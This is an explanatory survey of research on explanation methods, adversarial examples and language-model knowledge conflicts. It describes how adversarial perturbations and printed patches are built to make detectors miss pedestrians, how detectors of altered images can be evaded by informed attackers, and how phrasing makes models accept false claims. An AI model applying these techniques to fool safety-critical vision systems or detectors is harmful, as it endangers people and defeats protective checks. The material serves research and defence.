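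They designed the test to be easy. Real models differ in their design and training data as well as their starting points, so their maps vary more and a fault is harder to notice. A company that has trained one very large model also doesn't have 12 normal copies to compare it with.

### Six methods on the same X-rays

Adebayo and colleagues may have underestimated attribution maps because of the gradient-based methods they tested. Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, compared a wider selection of methods on classifiers that diagnose an enlarged heart from chest X-rays. They added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanting dark area to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive training images, and to the same share of positive test images. The classifiers' test scores rose with that share and were almost perfect at 100%, so an engineer who looked only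 at the scores would have preferred the most faulty classifier.

The six methods included guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM. Two others, LIME and SHAP, hide patches of the picture. SHAP uses an idea from game theory to score each patch by the average amount it adds to the output over many combinations of the other patches. If showing the tag adds 0.6 when the lungs are hidden and 0.2 when they are visible, the tag's score is 0.4. Gifsplanation generates counterfactual images. Attri-Net replaces the classifier with one that draws a map for each disease and bases its prediction on those maps alone.

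The researchers measured what fraction of the planted cue's pixels were in the top 10% of scores on each map. If a tag covers 400 pixels and 300 of them are in the top 10%, the score is 0.75. Each test used up to 100 images, all ones where adding the cue reversed the diagnosis, so the researchers knew that the classifier relied on the cue. A good method should score close to 0 for the classifier trained without the cue, and higher as the share of contaminated images rises.

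SHAP was very good at finding the tag but had difficulty with the bright lines, probably because they were too long to fit inside one patch, as the small tag did. Attri-Net was the most consistent across the three cues and the only method that highlighted the lines in a way people could recognise. Guided backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the classifier relied on the cue, which is expected because its maps depend mainly on the image.

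Sun and colleagues conclude that SHAP and Attri-Net can reliably identify this kind of fault. They show that an engineer should choose SHAP over guided backpropagation, and that poor results for one family of methods do not mean all methods fail. But every image in the main measure contained the cue, so the study tested how well the tools display a fault once someone is looking at the right image. The study did not involve people, although Sun and colleagues call experiments with people the ultimate test of usefulness. Attri-Net also cannot explain an existing classifier, because a developer has to replace the classifier with Attri-Net.

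### Searching for cues that nobody has named

Later tools try to find a cue without an engineer having to suspect it first. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* presents a method that takes a test image, finds training images that would push the model's weights in a similar direction, and highlights the pixels in those training images that account for the similarity. The method can therefore reveal a patch in a training image even when the test image has none. The paper reports finding patch-based shortcuts that ordinary attribution maps missed, though an engineer still has to recognise the patch as a problem.

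*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) automates more of the search. It maps the connections between concepts inside a vision transformer, a common type of image network, and flags concepts that strongly affect a class but rarely appear with it. This would expose a network that relies on snow to recognise wolves, but only if few of the wolves in the comparison pictures were in snow. If all of them were, the two concepts would always appear together and the search would flag neither.

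*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) independently tested SpRAy, which had found the blue padding on aeroplane pictures by grouping heat maps. The setting was harder, with small datasets, very strong shortcuts and few conflicting examples, as a medical developer might have. SpRAy struggled when the cue was complex or the conflicting examples were very rare. This also matters for repair, because most of the repair methods tested needed labels showing which images contained the cue. Methods based on explanations generally worked better than the others, and the most consistent one, which adds generated counterfactual images to the training data, did not need those labels.

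## Images altered to deceive, and the explanations computed for them

Snow, copyright tags and hospital markers are easy to recognise once a heat map highlights them. The change in an adversarial example may be impossible for a person to recognise, because it can consist of tiny adjustments spread over the whole picture, and this makes an explanation hard to check by eye. Researchers have still tried to use explanations to detect altered images, on the theory that a fooled model reaches its answer in an unusual way.

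### The most damaging small change

Let *x* be a picture, *y* its correct label and *δ* a list of changes, one for each pixel value. An attacker who must keep the size of the change within a limit ε looks for

the *δ* that maximises error(*x* + *δ*, *y*), subject to size(*δ*) ≤ ε.

If the model's answer for *x* + *δ* is wrong, the altered picture is an adversarial example. The size of the alteration is often measured by the largest change to any single pixel value, so an attacker with a limit of ε can alter every pixel, but none by more than ε. Adversarial training, one of the most successful defences, uses the same formula to find the worst change to each training picture, then adjusts the model to reduce its error on the altered pictures.

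The simplest case is a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose it has 1,000 inputs, its weights average 0.1 in absolute value, and the attacker may change each input by 0.01. The attacker raises every input with a positive weight and lowers every input with a negative one, so all the changes push the score in the same direction. The score moves by

1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1.0.

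If the model answers "cat" for scores above zero, lowering a picture's score of 0.6 by 1.0 changes the answer. In general, the attacker can move a linear score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight is 0.1 or −0.1, they typically move the score by only about 0.03, so a model can handle random noise well and still be easy to attack. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, also name the large number of inputs as a reason such attacks succeed, citing Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014).

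### Fragile patterns that predict the label

The linear example does not explain why a trained network would give weight to so many faint details. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the details carry real information about the label. They treat a feature as a function *f* that measures how strongly some pattern is present, with *y* equal to +1 for one class and −1 for the other. A feature is useful if

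average of *y* × *f*(*x*) > 0,

and robustly useful if the average stays above zero after the worst allowed change to each picture. Suppose a measure of pointed ears averages 0.8 on this scale, and the worst change lowers it to 0.7. A faint texture averages 0.9, but the worst change lowers it to −0.5. Ordinary training favours the texture, since it predicts the label better on unaltered pictures. Such a feature is not necessarily a shortcut, because it may keep predicting the label on new pictures for as long as nobody interferes with them.

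To test this idea, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looked mislabelled to people. They chose a new class for each picture, altered the picture slightly until a standard network assigned it to that class, and gave it the new label. A picture labelled "cat", for example, might still look like a dog. They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled ones.

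| Training pictures | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new class determined by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, so guessing would score 10%. The bottom row is the most convincing result. If every dog is labelled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will wrongly call the dogs in the test set cats. To score 43.7%, the network must have learned from the slight alterations, because they were the only thing besides the visible animal that was connected with the labels.

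Networks trained separately on similar data learn many of the same fragile features, so an alteration designed for one network often fools another. Ilyas and colleagues also concluded that an explanation of a model that relies on fragile features cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. A speckled attribution map may therefore be accurate, and a tool that tidies it up may hide what the model uses.

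The experiment has held up well. Several research groups published replies, and *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reports that even the initial sceptics eventually replicated and extended the results. But fragile features do not explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite examples, constructed by Nakkiran, that do not exploit such features and from which a new network learns nothing useful.

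Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how common these exceptions are. For each network they attacked, they trained four more that differed only in their random starting points. An altered picture that also changed the other four networks' answers probably exploited a pattern in the data. If it fooled only the attacked network, they called it an adversarial bug, meaning a flaw specific to that network.

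Small changes to a picture usually undid adversarial bugs. When Crawford and colleagues slightly cropped, rotated or recoloured pictures from an ordinary attack, 95.1% still received the attacker's label. Of the pictures designed to fool only one network, 3.9% still received the attacker's label and 85.7% went back to the correct one. Very weak attacks often relied on bugs, while stronger ones mostly manipulated fragile features.

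Crawford and colleagues also qualified another of the 2019 results. Ilyas and colleagues had made a second training set meant to contain only robust features, and found that ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust network. When Crawford and colleagues replicated this, the network classified only 2.0% of pictures correctly under a stronger attack, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. They found that the supposedly robust pictures still contained fragile features.

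*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the finding about fragile features to medical images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies ordinary test images on which adversarially trained networks do better than standard ones, and attributes the difference to fragile features that mislead the standard networks even without an attacker. It also cites a 2023 objection that these features are useful only when a network learns from labels.

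### Shapley values as a fingerprint

Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, used the idea of fragile features to build a detector for altered images. A small alteration can change a network's answer from "car" to "cat" by changing fragile features, but it leaves most robust car features in place. The contributions of features to the answer "cat" should therefore differ from their contributions when the image shows a real cat. They measured these contributions with Shapley values.

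Shapley values, the scores behind SHAP, divide the credit for a model's output among its input features. Suppose a model outputs 0 with neither of two features, 0.2 with only feature A, 0.4 with only B, and 1.0 with both. Each feature's credit depends on which is added first, so the method averages over both orders.

| Order | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.2 | 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
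| B, then A | 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The two values add up to 1.0, the full output. Ten features can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so programs such as SHAP estimate the average. Even estimates are slow for whole pictures. *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection for Deep Learning based Relative Pose Estimation* (2023), which concerns spacecraft cameras, therefore scores 1,000 neurons in an inner layer instead of the 345,600 pixels of a 720 × 480 picture.

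Fidel and colleagues also used the last layer before the output, where neurons tend to respond to larger patterns than single pixels. Their CIFAR-10 network had 64 neurons in that layer and ten classes, so each picture produced 640 Shapley values. They computed these values for normal pictures and for pictures altered by various attack methods, then trained a small network to tell them apart. They did the same for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. To test the detector on unfamiliar attacks, they also left one attack method at a time out of training and tested on that method.

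| | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Test pictures, normal and altered | 9,339 and 7,995 | 9,910 and 9,679 |
| AUROC, attack methods used in training | 0.966 | 0.967 |
| AUROC, attack methods left out of training | 0.965 | 0.973 |

These are excellent scores, and the detector did as well on attack methods not used in its training. The share of altered pictures it catches depends on how many false alarms the user accepts, so an AUROC of 0.966 does not mean that it caught 96.6% of them. Fidel and colleagues report that the detector caught a high share for most attack methods when it flagged 5% of normal pictures. Nearly half the pictures in their test set were altered. If only one picture in 1,000 were altered, the same setting would produce about 50 false alarms for each altered picture.

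It is also unclear how much the explanations contributed, because Fidel and colleagues did not train the same detector directly on the neurons' activations. In a network like their CIFAR-10 classifier, the last inner layer feeds a linear step that produces the class scores. For a linear step, a neuron's Shapley value is its weight multiplied by the difference between its activation and its average activation. Apart from the final conversion of scores into probabilities, the 640 Shapley values may therefore contain little information beyond the 64 activations.

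Others have built similar detectors. *Explaining Away Attacks Against Neural Networks* (2020) applied simple off-the-shelf classifiers to SHAP values for 10,000 pairs of ImageNet pictures and reported high accuracy against three versions of one attack. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting* (2025) applied the same approach to attacks on networks of connected devices and reported 99.5% accuracy against one standard attack and similar results against two others.

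### Attackers who know about the detector

A standard attack tries to fool only the classifier. An attacker who knows that a detector is also in use can look for a change that fools both, and a detector exposed only to standard attacks may not withstand this. Fidel and colleagues left such attackers to future work, noting that they would have some difficulty because ordinary gradient methods do not apply directly to the calculation of SHAP values. This difficulty does not guarantee that the detector is secure.

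*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) re-examined ten other detectors of deceptively altered images and concluded that detection was much harder than their designers had believed.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved more generally that a classifier and detector that together handle every change up to size ε can be used to classify pictures correctly despite changes up to ε/2. Suppose the detector accepts the original picture and rejects any version altered by up to ε that the classifier gets wrong. Given a picture that an attacker may have changed by up to ε/2, one could search all pictures within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and use the classifier's answer for that one. The search must succeed because the original is within range. Any picture it finds is within ε of the original, so the detector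 would have rejected it if the classifier's answer were wrong.

This search would take far too long in practice, but it shows that a reliable detector would amount to a reliable classifier for changes half as large. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than anyone knew how to build. Their designers had probably tested them against attacks that were too weak. Fidel and colleagues' results give little reason to expect their detector to succeed against an informed attacker, though Tramèr's work does not show that it would fail.

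### Maps that change while the answer stays the same

Explanations can be as sensitive to small changes as predictions are. Ghorbani and colleagues took 512 ImageNet pictures that a network classified correctly and compared their attribution maps before and after slightly altering the pictures. When they randomly raised or lowered each pixel value by 8 brightness levels, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. This was true of gradient maps, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP.

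Alterations chosen to disturb the maps had much larger effects, without changing the predicted label or significantly changing the network's confidence. In a picture of a trailer truck, the highlighting moved to a cloud above the truck. Alterations also changed the rankings of influential training images. For a test set of 200 roses and sunflowers, only two of the five most influential training images typically remained in the top five.

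This can happen because many networks behave like different linear models in different regions of their input. For example, suppose a model has two inputs, *a* and *b*, and outputs the larger of 3*a* + *b* and *a* + 3*b*.

| *a* | *b* | Output | Gradient for *a* | Gradient for *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1.00 | 4.03 | 3 | 1 |
| 1.00 | 1.01 | 4.03 | 1 | 3 |

Each input changed by 0.01 and the output did not change, yet the ranking in the gradient map reversed. Both maps are correct, since each shows how the model would respond to further small changes to the input it was computed for. Ghorbani and colleagues likewise say that the methods they tested still calculated the right quantity, and that the maps changed because the network responds so differently at nearby points.

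Methods that do not use gradients have this problem too. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) added slight random noise to handwritten digits. The network's probabilities barely changed, but the explanations varied considerably, and LIME's varied most. People can also deliberately make explanations misleading, as *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) warns. One map of one picture is therefore weak evidence. The evidence about the aeroplane padding and the X-ray markers was stronger because researchers found patterns across many maps and then changed the inputs to test them.

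### Do adversarially trained models give clearer maps?

Image models that have learned to ignore fragile features mostly have cleaner maps, as we would expect if those features make maps speckled. Their maps highlight fewer pixels, and the highlighted areas look more like objects. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* shows the contrast on medical scans, where a robust network's map was more anatomically meaningful.

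The linear model helps to explain this. An attacker who can change each input by ε can move the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so adversarial training favours a small sum. Suppose pixel A differs by 1 between two classes, pixel B differs by 0.5, and the model's scores for the classes must differ by 1. A weight of 1 on A alone is enough. Weights of 0.8 on A and 0.4 on B also work, but they sum to 1.2, so adversarial training favours ignoring B. Penalising the sum of squared weights instead would make 0.8 and 0.4 the best choice, and the map would show both pixels.

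Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer. As the amount of data and the width of the network grow and the attack size shrinks, a close variant of adversarial training selects, from the most accurate classifiers, one with both a low average sum of absolute gradients and low network complexity. In experiments on larger networks, even weak adversarial training made the maps sparser while keeping accuracy close to that of standard training. Limiting the attack by straight-line distance, instead of by the largest single change, did not make the maps sparser by their measure.

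*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) offers a complementary hypothesis, based on a simple model that learns to reproduce its inputs. It proposes that training removes fragile features because each one an attacker can flip adds to the error.

Making saliency maps clearer can greatly reduce accuracy. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) compared standard and adversarially trained networks on three image datasets. Its sparsity score is higher when fewer pixels account for more of the map.

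| Standard → adversarial training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Sparsity of gradient maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% → 79.9% | 9.5% → 67.7% | 0.54 → 0.74 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9% → 80.5% | 4.8% → 54.3% | 0.49 → 0.68 |
| ImageNette | 96.3% → 70.8% | 1.6% → 12.2% | 0.51 → 0.53 |

On ImageNette, which has the most detailed pictures of the three collections, adversarial training lowered accuracy by more than 25 points and made the maps hardly any sparser. It made maps steadier under random noise on all three collections, but a second measure of stability, the change in the map divided by the change in the model's output, became slightly worse. Bhusal and colleagues see this as a real trade-off, and reduced it by smoothing the activations in an early layer. Some of it may come from the measure itself, because adversarial training keeps the output steadier, and dividing by a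 smaller change gives a larger ratio.

They also showed gradient maps to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. On a five-point scale, average trust in the model's classification rose from 2.02 with standard training to 3.08 with adversarial training, and to 3.14 with smoothing. This shows that people prefer cleaner maps, but not that the maps help them judge a model, because the students were not asked to find a fault. They might have trusted a faulty model just as much if its map was clean. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) similarly notes that keeping maps stable does not guarantee that the model uses the right features.

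The benefit may disappear for data other than images. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* notes that robust features in other kinds of data do not always match patterns people can perceive, and that adversarial training can then make explanations less faithful. Even for images, an engineer who adversarially trains a second network to get a readable map learns little about the first, because the map describes only the second. The first may still rely on the speckles.

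### Patches against vision-language models in 2026

An attacker cannot adjust every pixel of a street camera's picture, but could wear a shirt with a printed pattern to fool it. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, tested patches of this kind in October 2026. They compared six object detectors with five vision-language models small enough to run on a robot or in a car. Each model had to draw a box around the one person in a picture, and they designed a separate patch for each model to suppress that box. They added the patches to the pictures only digitally, so the results do not show how well the patches would work on a real shirt.

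A patch can hide a person just by covering part of the body. Liang and colleagues therefore counted only pictures in which the model still found the person behind a plain grey patch of the same size. They tested on 331 pictures similar to those used to design the patches, and on 999 street scenes recorded from a moving vehicle. The table gives the percentage of counted pictures on which selected models failed because they drew no box or drew one in the wrong place, sometimes around the patch itself.

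| Model | Similar pictures: no box | Similar pictures: misplaced box | Street scenes: no box | Street scenes: misplaced box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B (vision-language) | 56.7 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 30.8 |
| PaliGemma 2-3B (vision-language) | 53.4 | 1.9 | 8.9 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B (vision-language) | 0.0 | 20.2 | 0.0 | 39.7 |
| GDINO-Tiny (detector with text prompts) | 49.4 | 14.2 | 8.8 | 53.3 |
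| GDINO-Base (detector with text prompts) | 29.9 | 25.0 | 1.4 | 38.9 |
| YOLO11s (standard detector) | 72.8 | 5.5 | 81.5 | 4.6 |

Under distribution shift, the failures of InternVL3-2B and the two GDINO detectors changed from missing boxes to misplaced ones. A planning program gets no sign that a well-formed box is in the wrong place. YOLO11s still failed mainly by drawing no box, and so did PaliGemma 2-3B, though missing boxes made up a smaller share of its failures than before. Qwen3-VL-2B, which writes the coordinates as ordinary text, gave a box every time, so all its failures were misplaced boxes even before the shift.

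InternVL3-2B's figures for street scenes also rest on only 305 pictures, because it was poor at finding pedestrians there even without a patch. Rewording the request lowered InternVL3-2B's overall failure rate on similar pictures from 57.7% to as little as 28.0%, but raised that of another model, MiniCPM-V 4.6, from 9.2% to as much as 42.7%.

On a real street, later software may not notice when a detector fails to draw a box around a person, because drawing no box is also correct when the pavement is empty. Liang and colleagues regard a missing box as a failure that later software can notice, which is true in their test because every picture contained a person.

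### Finding the weakness before the attack

Liang and colleagues measured vulnerability by attacking the models, without using an explanation tool. Whether an explanation could have revealed the same weakness in advance depends on what it reports. In a linear model, the gradient map is the same for every picture, because the gradient for each input value is its weight. But an attack that lowers the score by 1.0 changes the answer for a picture with a score of 0.6 and not for one with a score of 5.0, so the map cannot show which picture is vulnerable.

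An engineer could better estimate whether small pixel changes would alter a model's decision by adding up the absolute gradients, multiplying by ε (the largest change allowed to each pixel) and comparing the result with the score. This calculation uses the gradient values directly, so it doesn't require a map of them. It is exact for a linear model but only approximate for a deep network, where it can be badly wrong if the gradient is close to zero at the original picture but grows a short distance away. Running an attack is a more direct test. A successful attack produces a picture that proves the weakness, while a failed one is less conclusive because a better attack might succeed.

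Speckled explanation maps can suggest that a model relies on fragile features, but they do not measure how easily an attacker could exploit those features. There is better evidence that a detector can identify altered images by comparing their explanations with those for normal images. That evidence covers only attacks like those tested, by attackers who do not try to evade the detector.

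## Language models given contradictory information

A language model learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of text. It can then answer questions from what it learned in training, from documents in its prompt, or from both. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, follow an earlier survey in listing three places where contradictions arise:

- Between the prompt and what the model learned. A programmer writes that a Python function no longer exists, but the model's training data contained many programs that call it.
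- Between passages of one prompt. A user asks which university Alvaro Mata attended in 2030. One passage places him at Cleveland State in the early 2000s. Another, dated December 2038, celebrates his 14 years at Macquarie, so he arrived in about 2024 and the answer is Macquarie.
- Between facts in the training data. One biography sends the fictional Niels Cavalli to the University of Ukopnwm, and another, otherwise almost identical, sends him to the University of Ohfgrgr.

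When a prompt contradicts what a language model learned in training, the right answer can depend on what the user wants, whereas a picture with a cat's shape and an elephant's texture still shows a cat. A model should usually accept that a function no longer exists, since the change may be more recent than its training data, but it usually shouldn't accept that London is the capital of France.

### When the prompt contradicts what the model learned

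Sun and colleagues used the same facts in different tasks to test how contradictions affect language models. They chose questions that each model answered consistently, then added a passage that agreed with the model's answer, a plausible passage that contradicted it, or an implausible one. When told to answer only from its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% with the agreeing passage, 71.8% with the implausible contradiction and 33.7% with the plausible one. When told to use only the passage, it sometimes relied on its own knowledge instead, and scored about 31 points lower with an implausible contradiction than with an agreeing passage. Contradictions had little effect when the task was to copy a sentence.

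Contradictory information also affects language models that grade other models' answers. In one example, the reference answer was that people can treat a toothache at home. The answer to be graded agreed, but repeated advice from a deliberately absurd passage, including putting motor oil on the tooth. GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous. Rejecting the advice would be right in a conversation with a patient, but GPT-4o's task was only to compare the answer with the reference.

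The wording of a false claim also affects whether models accept it. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models with false claims phrased in 19 styles. On average, "Remember that London is the capital of France" persuaded models more than a statement that somebody's brother believes it. Larger models, and models with extra training in following instructions, accepted fewer of the claims.

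In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) tested three Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers). They asked each model to solve a problem in Python, picked a function or operator from its solution, told the model that Python had removed that feature, and asked it to solve the problem again. In another version, they said that a new function had replaced the old one.

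| Share of answers that ignored the instruction | 1 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still used the "removed" function | 94.9% | 84.4% | 82.6% |
| Still used the "removed" operator | 94.7% | 91.9% | 89.4% |
| Used the old function and not its replacement | 83.3% | 75.8% | 52.2% |

These rates are high, but the instructions were false, and most of the code that didn't follow them ran correctly in ordinary Python. Few programmers would believe that Python had removed an operator. The results therefore show how strongly the models kept to familiar code, which would be a fault only if the feature had really been removed.

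Larger models followed the programming instructions somewhat more often, but they followed the prompt less often on questions of fact. When the prompt gave a false capital for a country, the smallest model repeated it 47.7% of the time and the largest 0.5%. For winners of Olympic events, which are more obscure, the figures were 100% and 76.7%.

### What probes and steering can prove

A probe is a simple classifier that learns from a model's activations, like the one inside TCAV. Researchers label many prompts, for example as "conflict" or "no conflict", and record the activations at one layer. A linear probe then learns a weight for each activation and calculates

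probability of conflict = σ(sum of weight × activation + constant),

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. If the probe does well on new prompts, the activations contain information that predicts the label.

A model may not use the information that a probe detects. Suppose activation A is 1 when two documents disagree and 0 when they agree, but the model's answer depends only on activation B. A probe that reads A would be right every time, yet changing A would never change the answer. Like TCAV's classifiers, the probe may also rely on something that accompanies the conflict, such as a longer prompt.

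Activation steering tests whether the activations affect the answer. Researchers average the activations for two groups of prompts, subtract one average from the other to get a direction, and add that direction while the model is working:

new activations = old activations + strength × direction.

If shifting a model's activations along a direction changes its answers much more than an equally large shift in a random direction, the activations along that direction have a causal effect on the answers. But a large shift may produce behaviour that would never arise in normal use, so researchers should keep the shift close to the size of differences that occur naturally.

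Bae and colleagues tried both methods. Their probes were about 98% to 99% accurate on factual questions and 100% accurate on code. But probes trained on factual questions and tested on code were only about 50% accurate in most layers. Accuracy peaked at 80.65% in one layer of the largest model and fell to 28.4% in one layer of the 3-billion-parameter model, where the signal the probe had learned was evidently reversed on code. All the conflicting code prompts contained the word "deprecated", so the perfect scores on code may reflect wording more than any general sign of conflict.

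Steering along the probes' directions had much weaker effects. Bae and colleagues found that, averaged over both directions, it made a model switch to the intended source of knowledge no more than 23.1% of the time on any dataset, even though the probes had been almost perfect.

### Passages that disagree

In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (September 2026), Yang, Liu and colleagues published 5,781 samples with contradictory passages and tested seven models on them. Three of the six types of conflict have one correct answer. In temporal conflicts, like the one about Alvaro Mata, the model must work out which passage applies to a given date. Misinformation conflicts mix accurate passages with false ones. In inferential conflicts, the contradiction appears only after combining several statements, and the correct answer is sometimes "uncertain".

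| Accuracy | Inferential | Misinformation | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43.6% | 61.5% | 68.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 44.3% | 54.6% | 61.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.4% | 38.6% | 65.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 44.1% | 51.4% | 64.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 35.7% | 51.8% | 63.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38.4% | 46.0% | 49.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.8% | 27.5% | 19.5% |

The newest of these models date from 2025, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better. The misinformation task is also hard for anyone without background knowledge. In one sample, the question is whether a drug reverses lung scarring in mice, and two of the three passages are false, so trusting the majority gives the wrong answer.

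For the other three types, every passage is valid and a good summary should draw on all of them. The passages may describe different people with the same name, give different levels of detail, or take opposing views. Yang and colleagues used Shapley values to estimate how much each passage contributed to a summary. For every combination of passages, they measured the probability that a small, separate language model assigned to the summary.

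| First passage's share of the contribution, Llama 3.1 8B | Shared name | Level of detail | Opposing views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough share if all passages counted equally | 34% | 19% | 22% |
| Original order | 69.0% | 38.4% | 35.0% |
| Shuffled order | 59.0% | 35.3% | 47.4% |

Yang and colleagues present the shuffling as a failed remedy, but it is also a useful control. It made the content of the first passage random, and that passage still contributed most, so its position must matter. All seven models favoured earlier passages. The separate language model might share this preference and exaggerate the effect, though the scores agreed with human ratings about as well as two people agreed with each other.

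The researchers then trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to tell conflicting prompts from consistent ones. For most types of conflict, AUROC exceeded 0.85 in the middle and later layers, even though this model answered most of the reasoning questions wrongly. They conclude that models often detect a conflict internally but still rely too heavily on earlier evidence. However, they made the consistent prompts by removing passages, so the probes may partly have measured prompt length. The probes were close to chance on news articles that disagreed in emphasis but did not directly contradict each other.

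Their repair starts from a comparison. For each sample, they recorded the activations when the model read all the passages together, and when it read each passage alone. The average of the single-passage activations served as a neutral centre. The combined activations leaned towards the first passage in every layer, so the researchers calculated

steering direction = average neutral centre − average combined activations,

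scaled it to length 1, and added it each time the model generated a word. They needed a fifth of the data to calculate the direction, but no correct answers. They compared it with context steering, which strengthens reliance on the prompt as a whole without favouring any passage.

| Accuracy | No steering | Context steering | Steering towards the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, inferential | 24.8% | 34.2% | 37.0% |
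| Llama 3.1 8B, misinformation | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, temporal | 19.5% | 34.7% | 38.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b, inferential | 35.7% | 42.1% | 45.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b, misinformation | 51.8% | 52.6% | 56.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b, temporal | 63.2% | 65.5% | 64.1% |

Steering towards the centre helped, and it made summaries more balanced in five of six comparisons. But on Llama, context steering, which does not correct for position, produced more than half of each gain. The results are therefore stronger evidence that steering works than that the preference for earlier passages caused most of the errors. Steering towards the centre also slightly reduced the share of claims in the reasoning answers that were supported by the passages, by 1.3 to 4.7 points.

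### Two biographies of the same person

A model can also learn contradictory facts in training and then give either one, even when no document in the prompt causes the conflict. To create this problem, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, invented 2,000 people and wrote a biography of each. For 1,000 of these people, they added a second biography with a different university or employer. They trained four small language models on all the biographies, and a clean copy of each model on only one biography per person.

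The models learned both versions. When asked to complete a contradictory fact about a person, GPT-2 XL gave the two answers average probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41. Simply rewording the question produced both answers for 48.6% of these people in GPT-2 XL, and for about two-thirds in the other models.

Pham and colleagues used the logit lens to trace where the answers diverged. It converts each layer's activations into word probabilities as though that layer were the last. Up to about layer 40 of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, certainty rose at the same rate in the clean and conflicted copies. After that, it kept rising in the clean copy but fell in the conflicted one. The other three models showed a similar pattern. The logit lens can misrepresent what a layer does, so the researchers also intervened.

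They copied activations from the clean model into the conflicted one and counted how often its answer switched to the clean model's answer. They also strengthened selected attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. The table gives the range of results across the four models for the invented people and a collection of real-world facts.

| Intervention | Invented people | Real-world facts |
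|---|---|---|
| Copy the best single layer from the clean model | 21.4% to 66.5% | 14.1% to 42.5% |
| Copy 30 selected heads from the clean model | 68.1% to 97.8% | 35.4% to 61.1% |
| Strengthen 30 selected heads fivefold | 83.9% to 99.4% | 48.3% to 77.7% |

This is good evidence that the selected heads affect which version the model gives. But the highest figures are less surprising than they look, because the researchers chose which heads to strengthen by how much they supported the desired answer. Anyone using this as a repair would first have to know both answers and which was true. The lower success on real facts also shows how much results from planted contradictions can overstate control over natural ones.

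Pham and colleagues found no sign of a shared mechanism for resolving contradictions. When they intervened only on attention heads that had ranked highly for at least half of the people, success on real-world facts was between 2.8% and 29.3%. A more thorough search might find a shared mechanism, but the results suggest that separate parts of the model recall each version of a fact and the stronger signal determines the output.

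### Worked examples with flipped labels

A prompt can teach a task through worked examples, such as film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative". If the user swaps all the labels, the examples contradict what the labels mean. Researchers usually score answers against the original labels, so a model that followed the swapped examples perfectly would score 0%, and one that ignored them would score as usual.

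Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, found that only large models followed flipped labels on the examples in a prompt. When every example label was flipped, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, measured against the correct labels, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Small models' accuracy changed little and often stayed above 50%. Instruction training made models less likely to follow flipped labels.

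Later results complicate the link with size. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model eight examples. On sentences from film reviews, it scored 92.5% with correct labels and 47.4% with flipped ones, so it followed the flipped rule about half the time. The prompt also included an instruction to classify sentiment in the ordinary way, so the right response is unclear. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even models with just over a billion parameters learned flipped labels on some tasks.

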